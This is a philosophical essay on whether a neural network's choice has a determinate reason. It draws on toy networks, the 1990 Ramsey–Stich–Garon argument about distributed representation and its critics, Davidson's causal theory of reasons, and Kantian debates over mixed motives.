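# Does a neural network's choice have a determinate reason?

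## The question and what would make an answer determinate

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many small steps of arithmetic, with settings learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. People ask large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to pick a candidate, a treatment or a flat, and then ask why they picked it. When people ask each other this kind of question, they usually expect one reason or a short list. But hundreds of quantities may each have had a small influence on a network's choice, and it is then unclear whether any of them was *the reason*, meaning the consideration that led the system to choose as it did, rather than one that would merely justify the choice.

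In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent bought one kind of thing, such as condos or refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed in the same five attributes, which for condos included ceiling height and floor area. For each agent the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the agent preferred whichever option had the larger weighted sum. The training data contained 50 choices for each agent but not the weights. The models' later choices still followed the weights closely. The weights that the researchers inferred from those choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

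Suppose such a model picks condo A over condo B. In this invented example, natural light adds 20 points to A's lead, quiet adds 15 and floor area adds 12, while ceiling height subtracts 18 and walkability subtracts 14, so A wins by 15 points. The sum is complete and anyone can check it. Which attribute was the reason? Light contributed most, but light alone would not have outweighed the two attributes that counted against A. A list of the model's weights does not help much, since it shows how much each attribute counts across many choices, but not what decided this one.

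### How a network reaches an output

The simplest artificial neuron is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a *threshold* and 0 otherwise. LibreTexts' *Perceptrons* uses the example of deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has weight 6, a willing companion 2, and nearby public transport 2. With a threshold of 5, the perceptron outputs 1 whenever the weather is good and 0 whenever it is bad, so the other two inputs never change the result, even though their weights are not zero. If the threshold drops to 3 and the weights stay the same, a companion and transport together are enough to produce a 1 in bad weather. How much a factor matters therefore depends on its weight, the threshold, and the other factors present.

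A network joins many units in layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes input units that pass their values to hidden units, which are called hidden because they lie between input and output. The hidden units compute their own values and pass them on until the signal reaches the output units. A negative weight lets one unit lower another's value. Most modern units output graded values rather than just 0 or 1. In a language model, the last layer produces an *output score*, or logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and a higher score makes that word or piece more probable. When the model picks condo A, the score for "A" is higher than the score for "B".

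Researchers speak of the *features* that raise or lower such scores. Yetman notes in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that some writers use "feature" to mean an internal state that represents something, while others use it to mean what the state represents. In this report, a feature is either a property of the input, such as quiet, or a direction in the network's activity that represents such a property.

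Two units are enough to explain what a direction is. Their activity at any moment is a pair of numbers. Suppose the pattern (1, 1) stands for "quiet" and the pattern (1, −1) stands for "bright". A flat that is both produces the sum of the two patterns, (2, 0). Half the sum of the two numbers gives the reading for quiet, and half of the first minus the second gives the reading for brightness. Both readings are 1, although neither unit is dedicated to quiet or to brightness.

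This is a small case of *distributed representation*. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, in which each item has its own unit. In a distributed code, each item corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit helps code many items. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder's observation that one common sense of the term requires only that an item take up many units. In that weaker sense, every item could still have its own group of units, so it is the sharing of units that matters for the question of reasons. Networks can even represent more features than they have units, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers call this superposition.

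Reading a feature off a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still represent nothing. Yetman therefore counts an internal state as representing a property if the state carries information about the property, the system can use that information to behave towards the property in ways that survive small disturbances, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

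Researchers test for a causal role with an *intervention*, in which they set some part of the network to a chosen value and see what changes. An ablation removes that part's contribution. In the two-unit code, a flat that is quiet but dark gives the activity (1, 1). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 1), which alters the readings for both features. The reading for quiet drops to one half, and the reading for brightness drops from zero to minus one half. Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" while replacing one component's value with the saved one. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that helps to produce the answer.

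### Two small networks

Real models are too large to follow step by step, so this report uses two networks that a reader can check by hand. In the *equal-weights case*, a single unit decides whether to approve a flat. It has nine inputs, one for each of nine features that a tenant might want, and every weight is 1. The unit approves if the sum is at least 5. The flat has seven of the features, and the unit approves it.

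In the *strong-and-weak case* there are six features, with weights 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The threshold is again 5. All six features are present, the sum is 9, and the unit approves. (Both units fire at the threshold as well as above it, unlike the festival unit. With whole-number weights the difference is harmless, since a threshold of 4.5 gives the same decisions under either rule.)

The first unit has 512 possible inputs and the second has 64, so a person could write out the decision for every input. If it is still unclear which feature was the reason, that is not because information is missing or the network is too large.

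### What "no determinate reason" can mean

The claim that a choice had no determinate reason can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A network's choice may have a reason that nobody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of murder inquiries that sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. One of the twins was guilty even before detectives could tell which. Similarly, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds like a riddle with no answer. Anyone who declares that a network's choice has no reason risks giving up too early.

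A choice may also have several reasons. If a woman leaves her job because the pay is poor and because the commute takes two hours, neither is *the* reason she left. The true answer has two parts, and both are known and settled.

Another possibility is that the question is underspecified, and each sharper version of it has an answer. The classic example is William James's story of the squirrel, which appears in *Introduction to William James*. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that its belly always faces him. James said that the man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. "Why did the model write this?" can be ambiguous in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets three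 requirements for a model that people can interpret: a measure of how removing each piece of the input changes the output, a breakdown of the output into contributions from separate concepts, and a way to retrieve the training examples that the model treats as similar to its output. Each of these answers a different version of the "why" question, and the answers need not be the same.

Finally, there may be no fact that answers the question. If someone adds grains of sand one at a time, it seems that no single grain turns the pile into a heap, and that neither more counting nor more thought about the word "heap" would identify one. Epistemicists, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, disagree. They hold that there is a sharp boundary but that people cannot know where it lies, so the number of grains needed to make a heap would be a fact that people don't know.

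A speaker can settle the squirrel case, but not the heap case, by saying which ordinary meaning she intends. The word "child" illustrates both. It can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can say which she meant without departing from ordinary English. But she cannot make it literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. If "the reason" is like "going round", we can resolve the matter by saying which sharper question we are asking, but if it is like "heap", a sharper question replaces the old one, and answering it does not show that the old one had an answer.

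### A definition of "determinate"

The logic of vague words lets us state this more exactly. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) proposes, roughly, that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on all ways of making it completely precise, an approach called *supervaluation*. Take a blob of paint on the border between pink and red. "The blob is red" is true if we draw the line on one side of the blob and false if we draw it on the other, so the sentence is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink or red" is true because it holds wherever we draw the line.

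A question about reasons is *determinate* if it has one right answer, which is true on every acceptable way of making the question precise. That answer may be unknown, and it may consist of two reasons, provided that the same two are right each time. An underspecified question is not determinate if its more precise versions have conflicting answers, even though each version is well posed.

The festival unit passes when its threshold is 5. On a sunny day, the weather is the answer whether we ask which input the decision depended on or which input added most to the sum. So a network with three non-zero weights can have a determinate reason for its output.

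On Fine's treatment of "or", "The light or the quiet was the reason" could be true on every way of sharpening the question even though neither half is true on all of them. Critics distrust this feature of supervaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their worry that a supervaluationist will assert that there is some day on which a person stops being a child, and then add that there is no sharp threshold. Similarly, "some feature was the reason" might be true on every sharpening although there is no feature that anyone could correctly name. That would be of little use to someone who wants to know why a model rejected her application, so it is safer to require that a named reason be determinate.

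The answer now depends largely on which sharpenings count as "acceptable". Fine's corresponding notion is admissibility, which he officially leaves undefined. A sharpening must at least respect the clear cases. Any sharpening of "bald" must include Yul Brynner, and no sharpening of "the reason" may pick out public transport for the festival unit on a sunny day. Beyond such cases, one has to argue for which sharpenings are acceptable. If many are, few of a network's choices will have determinate reasons, but many more will if only one sharpening can be shown to fit what people want from a reason.

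### Three sources of doubt

One ground for doubting that a neural network's choice has a determinate reason is that many factors each contribute a little to it. The equal-weights case has this form, and so does a decision by a committee of nine that needs five votes. This doubt therefore predates neural networks, and it would remain even if every part of a network were clearly labeled.

Another ground for doubting that a network's choice has a determinate reason is that the factors behind it may have no separate physical carriers. When a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions, the training changes connections that the similar pattern for gorillas also uses, so the network comes to expect that gorillas like onions too. Hinton and colleagues considered this an advantage, because it lets a network generalise without extra machinery. But it also means that one cannot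 point to the place where a particular item is stored. Training adds a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly, and the small effects add up. If two pieces of information share all their connections, it is hard to say what would make it true that one of them, and not the other, produced an output. Philosophers based an argument on this difficulty in 1990.

The remaining ground is that one network can fit several descriptions. The nine-input unit approves flats with at least five merits, but we could just as correctly say that it rejects flats with at least five shortcomings. Since the number of merits fixes the number of shortcomings, inspecting the unit would not settle whether a flat passed because it had enough merits or because it had few enough shortcomings. One could fairly call these two wordings of one description, but descriptions can also differ in the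 steps they attribute to a system. Yetman quotes the vision scientist David Marr as saying that several algorithms can often carry out the same process on the same representation. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took a related thought much further and held that any language allows indefinitely many rival translation manuals, all equally adequate.

None of these doubts implies the others. In the equal-weights case, the factors are many and small, but each feature has its own input line. The two-unit code can show the reverse. If a network approves a flat whenever its two units sum to at least 2, quiet flats pass, bright but noisy ones fail, and brightness makes no difference to a flat that is already quiet. Quietness alone decides the verdict, though no single unit carries it. A network whose verdict depends on one property, carried by one unit, can still fit two descriptions. If every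 quiet flat in its training data also stood away from main roads, "it approves quiet flats" and "it approves flats away from main roads" both match everything it has done. A quiet flat beside a main road would distinguish those two descriptions, but no flat would distinguish the counter of merits from the counter of faults.

The doubts also need different arguments. A theory of how to divide credit among nine votes doesn't establish whether features have carriers. An experiment that finds one feature's direction in a trained model and edits it successfully resolves the doubt about carriers for that feature, but it doesn't settle whether the feature was the reason for a choice to which forty others contributed. Resolving the doubt about rival descriptions requires a standard for when a description is true of a network's workings and not merely consistent with its outputs.

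## The 1990 argument that distributed networks leave no answer

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some neural networks it makes no sense to ask which stored piece of information led to a given output. They were writing about human belief and memory, and about connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with networks of simple units. They held that if a certain family of connectionist models is right about human memory, then so is eliminativism about beliefs, the claim that beliefs do not exist. Stich had already suggested, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the connectionist Paul Smolensky, that the success of such models would have radical consequences for common-sense psychology.

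Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like the networks they describe, then there are no beliefs. They do not argue that memory does work this way, and in 1990 they thought it too early to tell. A reader who is confident of connectionism can use the conditional to conclude that there are no beliefs, while a reader who finds that conclusion absurd can use it to reject connectionism. They expected some critics of connectionism to welcome it for the second purpose. They answered the objection that their small networks would never scale up into models of human memory by pointing out that a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so their claim would still hold.

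Only the middle of this argument matters for an artificial network's choice, and it applies whether or not the network resembles a human mind. The question is whether, when a network stores many things in the same connections, there is a fact about which of them led to a given choice.

### What people take for granted about beliefs

The first premise is about how people ordinarily think of beliefs, desires and similar states. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Ramsey and colleagues say that people take these states to be functionally discrete, to have meanings, and to help cause other such states and eventually behaviour. They call these claims together *propositional modularity*.

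A mental state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it without their other mental states changing. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have that belief, but given that background, nobody finds it odd that he could lose just that belief. The meanings of beliefs matter because people use them to predict each other. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow in the mountains, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

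Two longer examples deal with causes. In the first, Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either desire, together with its belief, could take her to the office, and she goes. On this account, people assume that either pair, or both, may have caused the trip, and that finding out which is an empirical matter. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though the wish to send e-mail might have brought her in if she had not wanted to see him.

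In the other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Even if he had known for months that the hotel was closed, he may not have used that knowledge this time.

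Stich later stated the assumption behind both examples as a principle of individual efficacy. Under this principle, it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in a particular episode, and the question typically has a determinate answer. Because of the word "typically", one puzzling inference would not refute the principle. Some philosophers, including Bogdan (2015), deny that common-sense psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. Even if they are right, the principle describes what a person usually wants to know when she asks why a network chose as it did, so it still matters whether networks satisfy it.

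### Networks A and B

The second premise is that some networks do not. Ramsey and colleagues restrict it to networks that store information across many connections, with no separate place for each proposition, and whose individual hidden units do not represent anything in particular. They also require that the network be offered as an account of psychology itself. If it were only an account of how the brain carries out a more traditional psychological process, separate beliefs could still exist at the higher level, much as a word processor still has documents when we describe it in terms of circuits.

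For contrast, they describe a *semantic network*, an older kind of memory model in which each proposition has its own node, joined by labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for one proposition without changing anything else. When the model searches its memory for an answer, only some nodes become active, and the node for the proposition that cats have paws may well not be among them.

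Their own model, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight an attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 followed by 00001111. The researchers trained it on 16 propositions, ten true (such as "Fish have gills") and six false (such as "Cats have fins"). They stopped when the output was reliably above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, everything the network has learned is stored in 73 numbers, made up of 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's sum).

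Whenever the network judges a proposition, it uses many of these numbers, and each of them also helps it judge many other propositions. No part of the network is the record of "Dogs have fur". In the semantic network, one could ask whether that record played a role in a given answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that this question has no clear meaning for Network A.

To illustrate this, they trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network the extra proposition would be an extra node, but A and B differ in many places, and no single difference can be identified as the added proposition. They also draw a conclusion about laws. People treat everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions, so philosophers call the predicate "believes that dogs have fur" *projectable*. Indefinitely many networks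 could store the information that dogs have fur, but on their view these networks share no projectable feature that can be described in terms of units and weights.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Training of this kind usually starts from random weights, and two networks that started differently would end up with different weights even if they had learned exactly the same propositions. Two networks can also differ widely when each is neatly organised inside. In the earlier two-unit code, (1, 1) stands for "quiet" and (1, −1) for "bright", but a second network might use the two patterns the other way round. A unit-by-unit comparison would then show the second unit rising for quiet flats in one network and falling for them in the other, although each network keeps the two properties perfectly separate.

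Network A also correctly judged propositions it had not been trained on, which makes the question about causes harder to dismiss as senseless. Its training set included "Dogs have legs" but neither "Cats have legs" nor "Cats have scales", and it affirmed the first of these new propositions and rejected the second. By the codes printed in the paper, "Cats have legs" differs from the learned truth "Cats have fleas" in two input units and from "Dogs have legs" in four, but it also differs from the learned falsehood "Cats have fins" in only two. Closeness of codes does not by itself settle what the affirmative answer rested on, since the network rejected "Cats have scales" even though the nearest trained proposition, "Cats have paws", is true. Ramsey and colleagues report the result to show that such networks can generalise, and do not ask which of the learned propositions was responsible.

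### From no separate states to no beliefs

The last step of the argument infers that there are no beliefs from the absence of discrete states. Replacing a theory does not always show that the things it described do not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but they still existed after Copernicus replaced his theory. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates these cases. They propose asking whether the new theory contains anything that could be identified with the old entities, and they admit that the answer will be a judgement call. Since they find nothing in Network A that could be a belief, they class beliefs with phlogiston.

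Stich soon lost confidence in this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he argues that it depends on what fixes the reference of a word like "belief". If the word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people ordinarily say about beliefs, then a few mistakes in common-sense psychology would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist. The same standard would probably rule out most of what science now recognises. If instead the word refers to whatever inner state people have been describing, however imperfectly, as the philosopher William Lycan suggested, then hardly any discovery could show that beliefs don't exist, and one might as well say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had assumed that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between these two. He now thought that for such cases there was no correct theory, and that the claim that beliefs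 don't exist was very likely neither true nor false.

This retreat does not undermine the second premise. There might be no determinate fact about which of a network's stored items produced an output, even if the claim that there are beliefs is true or is itself indeterminate.

### Three places to look for separate states

Critics suggested that such networks might contain discrete states that are not obvious. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across many memory addresses, so that even someone with a full list of the memory's contents would struggle to find it. But someone who knew enough about the system could erase that sentence and no other. A network might likewise store its propositions separately in a way that casual inspection of the weights does not reveal.

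Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to showing such a hidden code to be impossible, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case. They reply only that the burden of proof lies with the critic, who must show that a hidden code is likely as well as possible. That was a fair reply to a bare possibility. But it makes the second premise an empirical bet about trained networks, which researchers can now test with methods that did not exist in 1990. It also conflicts with the claim that the question about Network A makes no sense, because a question that a discovery could answer must make sense before the discovery.

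Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of four numbers. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, including times when they weren't thinking about kangaroos. People also have many beliefs at once, but a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time.

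This reply is convincing about long-standing beliefs. It has less force against the idea that a pattern of activity could be what produced a choice on one occasion, since a reason for a choice only has to be present when the choice is made. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no need for a single account of standing and active beliefs. Standing beliefs might be a matter of connection strengths and learning history, and the beliefs active in a particular episode a matter of the current activity of the hidden units. Although the network has only one pattern of activity at a time, that pattern can carry more than one active item. In the two-unit code, the pattern (2, 0) carries both "quiet" and "bright", and one can read off each.

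A third proposal identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when given that proposition. A disposition can last while nothing is happening, as a sugar cube stays soluble in a dry cupboard. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions endure but deny that they are separate causes. While the network is responding to one proposition, it is also disposed to respond in certain ways to "the hotel is closed" and "the train is out of service". Because the same weights underlie both dispositions, they can make no sense of the idea that the one concerning the train played a role on this occasion while the one concerning the hotel did not.

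Their argument depends on this reply more than on any other, and Egan attacks the inference behind it. Even if no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, it does not follow that the proposition's representation has no causal role, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects. Egan compares such a representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The gene's complex chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry, but geneticists are still right that the gene causes the disease.

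Egan shows that a representation can be a cause even if it is spread across the network. Clouseau's case also requires that a belief can play a role in one episode and not in another. Suppose that every proposition a network has learned is a cause of every output, because all of them share the weights. Then "Did the belief about the hotel play a role?" has a determinate answer, but that answer is yes whatever Clouseau was thinking about, so it can't distinguish one episode from another. Ramsey and colleagues sometimes write as if the question had no answer and sometimes as if many parts of the network always took part. Both conclusions conflict with the ordinary idea that some beliefs are inactive while others play a role, but only the first would mean that there is no fact to know.

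### Clark's counterfactual test

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that it must be possible to treat individual beliefs as causes, but denied that this requires propositional modularity. He proposed a test that does not depend on finding separate parts. As Stich reports it, a belief was active in producing an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she had not believed that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she had not believed that cats have fur. So the first belief was a cause of the call and the second was not, however thoroughly the two are mixed up in her memory.

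Clark's test identifies what lawyers call a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. In reply, Stich supposes that Clouseau had both beliefs but drew his conclusion only from the one about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The belief about the train then fails the test, although by hypothesis it was the cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion. He calls the conclusion overdetermined, but preemption is the more exact term when one cause produces an outcome that another would have produced in its absence.

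Stich's objection to the test is sound, but it assumes that there is a fact about which of Clouseau's beliefs was active. It shows that comparing the actual world with one in which Clouseau lacked the belief will sometimes miss that fact, which must depend on something about the process that actually took place. The objection therefore counts against networks only if nothing in their internal process distinguishes the active belief from the inactive one.

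The test is also hard to apply to Network A because it requires a clear sense in which the network might have lacked one belief. One could leave a proposition off the training list and train again, but the new network might still affirm it, just as Network A affirmed "Cats have legs" without having been trained on it. One could instead search for the smallest change to the 73 numbers that reverses the answer to one proposition, but that change might alter other answers too. These two methods could give different results. The choice of method hardly matters for the caller who saw the crash, because she does not dial on any reasonable way of imagining her without the belief.

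Clark later rejected more of the assumptions the two sides had shared. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich 1994) reviews a book in which he denies that common-sense psychology must treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". On this view, no discovery about networks could show that beliefs don't exist. But the view doesn't help a person who wants to know which consideration produced a particular choice, because a belief she correctly ascribes to the system may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

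### A counterexample and a dispute over "distributed"

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) challenge what they take to be an assumption of the 1990 argument, that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel built a small network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out.

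Ramsey replied that no part of his critics' network is both causally discrete and truly distributed, as their argument required. He was more inclined to agree with them on the separate issue of projectable predicates, and offered a revised account of what the 1990 paper should have said.

Much of the argument depends on what "truly distributed" means. According to LibreTexts, van Gelder had noted how weak the common sense of "distributed" was, and argued for a stronger one based on *superposition*, in which a network uses the same resources to represent different items. (This is broader than the sense in which a network holds more features than it has units.) If "truly distributed" means superposed in van Gelder's sense, then whether a truly distributed network can have discrete active states is a real question, and a single clear example would settle it. But if a network counts as truly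 distributed only when no description of it, however indirect, picks out separately active states, then the second premise is true by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether any particular trained network is truly distributed.

### When shared connections leave no fact

An invented network with two connections is enough to test the inference under the superposition reading. Two units feed one output, and an output of 2 or more stands for the conclusion that the butler is lying. The units take the values (1, 1) when Clouseau considers the claim about the hotel and (1, −1) when he considers the claim about the train. Adding 2 to each weight stores his belief that the hotel is closed. Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second stores his belief that the train no longer runs. The final weights are 3 and 1. Storing each belief changes both weights, so neither connection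 stores only one belief.

| What Clouseau considers | Activity of the two units | Output | Due to the hotel belief | Due to the train belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim about the hotel | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The claim about the train | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both claims | (2, 0) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The three rows are the three possibilities that ordinary thinking allows for Clouseau, and the network distinguishes them although it stores both beliefs in the same connections. Subtracting 2 from each weight removes only the belief about the hotel. The network then gives 0 for the claim about the hotel and still gives 2 for the claim about the train. So the inference from "stored in the same connections" to "no fact about which was active" is not valid in general. The beliefs stay separate because the two patterns of activity are at right angles, so what the network has learned about one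 does not affect its response to the other.

This network is much simpler than Network A. It has no hidden layer, its output is a plain sum, and its designer chose the patterns. Ramsey could say that the patterns are discrete parts, so the network is not truly distributed. The example shows only that shared connections do not by themselves prevent a network's choice from having a determinate reason.

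Adding one more belief to the example removes the answer. Suppose that the butler also claims to have dined with the cook, that considering this claim produces the activity (1, 0), and that Clouseau believes the cook was away. Adding 2 to the first weight stores that belief. The weights are now 5 and 1, and the claim about the hotel gives an output of 6, of which 4 is due to the hotel belief and 2 to the belief about the cook. But a network that had never stored anything about the cook could have the same weights, if it had stored the hotel belief at strength 3 instead of 2 and the train belief at strength 2 instead of 1. In that case all 6 points would be due to the hotel belief. The two networks would respond identically to every input, including the claim about the cook. Nothing in the finished network therefore determines whether the belief about the cook was active when Clouseau considered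 the hotel.

A record of the network's learning might settle the question if it had acquired its beliefs one at a time, but Network A's training method makes such a record hard to interpret. The method adjusts the weights repeatedly, and the size of each adjustment depends on how well the network already performs, and therefore on everything it has learned so far. Someone could add up all the adjustments made while "Dogs have fur" was the example, but the total would also reflect the other fifteen propositions.

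So the 1990 conclusion fails for networks that give each stored item its own units, and for networks that store items in shared connections but keep their patterns separable. It holds for networks in which several ways of dividing the weights among stored items fit equally well and nothing else favours one of them. Comparing Network A with Network B does not show which of the last two groups Network A belongs to, and neither would inspecting a list of Network A's 73 numbers. Larger networks may well be mixed, with some items separable and others not, in which case the answer would vary from one question to the next within a single model.

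Whether the 1990 argument applies also depends on what the question is about. The condo-choosing models of Plunkett and colleagues received each option's attributes in the prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether ceiling height affected one choice can change the height in the prompt and run the model again, and the 1990 argument gives no reason to think this is senseless. The argument applies to what the models had stored. Asking whether a later choice drew on an agent's twelfth training example or the thirty-first is much more like asking whether Network A affirmed "Cats have legs" because of the dogs' legs or the cats' fleas.

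Even if there is a clear fact about which beliefs were active, that fact may not determine which one was the reason. In the last row of the table, the hotel belief contributes 4 and the train belief 2, and the network needs only 2 to conclude that the butler is lying. Both beliefs were active, but either one alone would have led Clouseau to the same conclusion.

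## What ordinary reason-giving requires

Whether Clouseau had a reason for calling the butler a liar depends on what people mean by doing something *for* a reason. If they mean that exactly one consideration produced the action by itself, then Clouseau had no reason, since both of his beliefs were active and he needed only one. By that standard, many ordinary human actions would have no reason either, and it would be unsurprising that the same holds for networks.

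### Davidson's "because"

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in Davidson, 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a reason is related to the action it explains. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together a *primary reason*. If a man exercises to lose weight, his primary reason is his wish to lose weight and his belief that exercise will help. The attitude doesn't have to be a considered judgement. A man might give in to a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

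A person can have a primary reason for an action but perform it for a different reason. Suppose a man who wants to lose weight goes running only because he promised to keep a friend company. He wanted to lose weight and he ran, but he didn't run because he wanted to lose weight. To account for the difference between having a reason and acting because of it, Davidson argued that a primary reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

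Davidson was arguing against philosophers who thought that we explain an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver is approaching the turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows that people signal by raising an arm. Davidson replied that all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for a different reason, such as to wave at a friend. The pattern shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he acted on it. Davidson's case that reasons are causes rests largely on the lack of any other good account of the difference between having a reason and acting on it, so a good rival account would weaken his case.

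If Davidson is right, ordinary reason-giving requires a fact about which of a person's reasons operated, but more than one may have. He allows for several, although his formula that a primary reason for an action "is its cause" may suggest only one. Later in the paper he observes that what people afterwards call *the* reason was often, when the person acted, "one consideration among many, a reason". He also imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. Davidson thinks she may be mistaken about which motive made her do it. She can be mistaken only if there is a fact about what moved her, but the example doesn't rule out that both motives did.

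Davidson also denied that reasons must appear in the scientific laws that govern actions. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law about newspaper pages to connect the two events, and the laws that would predict the damage precisely might not mention hurricanes either. Similarly, the laws that connect a person's reasons with her actions might use only neurological, chemical or physical terms. So a consideration could cause a network's output even if it doesn't correspond to any simple set of units and weights, as long as something about the units and weights makes the causal claim true.

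Two of Davidson's qualifications matter when asking why a network made a choice. The first is that a reason for an action under one description may not be a reason for it under another. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On his view, this is one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but he has no reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, a model that picks condo A may also be picking the brighter condo, picking the condo listed first, and printing the letter "A". Someone who asks for its reason should say which of these she wants explained.

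The other qualification is that an attitude and belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. A guest might want to break his host's ugly vase, believe that dropping it would break it, and become so nervous at the thought that the vase slips from his hands. His wish and belief caused the vase to fall, but he didn't drop it for that reason. So even on Davidson's causal view, a researcher who finds that some feature affected a network's output has not yet shown that the feature was a reason for the output.

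### When duty and inclination would each have sufficed

Moral philosophers have argued at length about people who act with two motives, because Immanuel Kant appeared to say that an action has moral worth only if the agent acts from duty alone. In an example adapted from Pomona College's course notes on a 1981 paper by the philosopher Barbara Herman, Ruth tells a friend the truth. She wants to be honest with him, and she also believes that honesty is her duty. Either motive alone would have been enough. Did she act from the desire, from duty, or from both?

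Richard Henson proposed that such an action has moral worth if the motive of duty was sufficient by itself to produce it, according to Ferguson's summary in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*. Ruth's action passes this test, but her wish to be honest with her friend was also sufficient, so the test doesn't single out duty as the motive she acted from. If acting from a motive only means having a motive that would have been sufficient, Ruth acted from both.

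Herman thinks the action has moral worth if duty was its *primary* motive. The Pomona notes say that "primary" is hard to define, and claim only that a primary motive can coexist with others. But Herman does give the motive of duty a distinctive role, which is to limit what a person does from other motives. Someone with this motive asks whether what she wants to do would be wrong, and doesn't do it if the answer is yes. In Herman's example, a sympathetic man sees someone struggling with a heavy box and wants to help, although the box contains things stolen from a museum. Sympathy alone would lead him to help the thief. If he also cared about duty, he would hold back once he knew what was in the box.

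This suggests that two motives can play different roles in the same act. When a man helps an honest stranger with a box, he may act from sympathy while also making sure, out of a concern for duty, that he is doing nothing wrong. "He helped out of sympathy" and "he helped because it was all right to" would then both be true. Ruth's case is harder because duty requires her to be honest rather than merely permitting it, so duty could have prompted her as well as limited her. To call duty her primary motive, Herman needs some fact about Ruth besides each motive being sufficient on its own.

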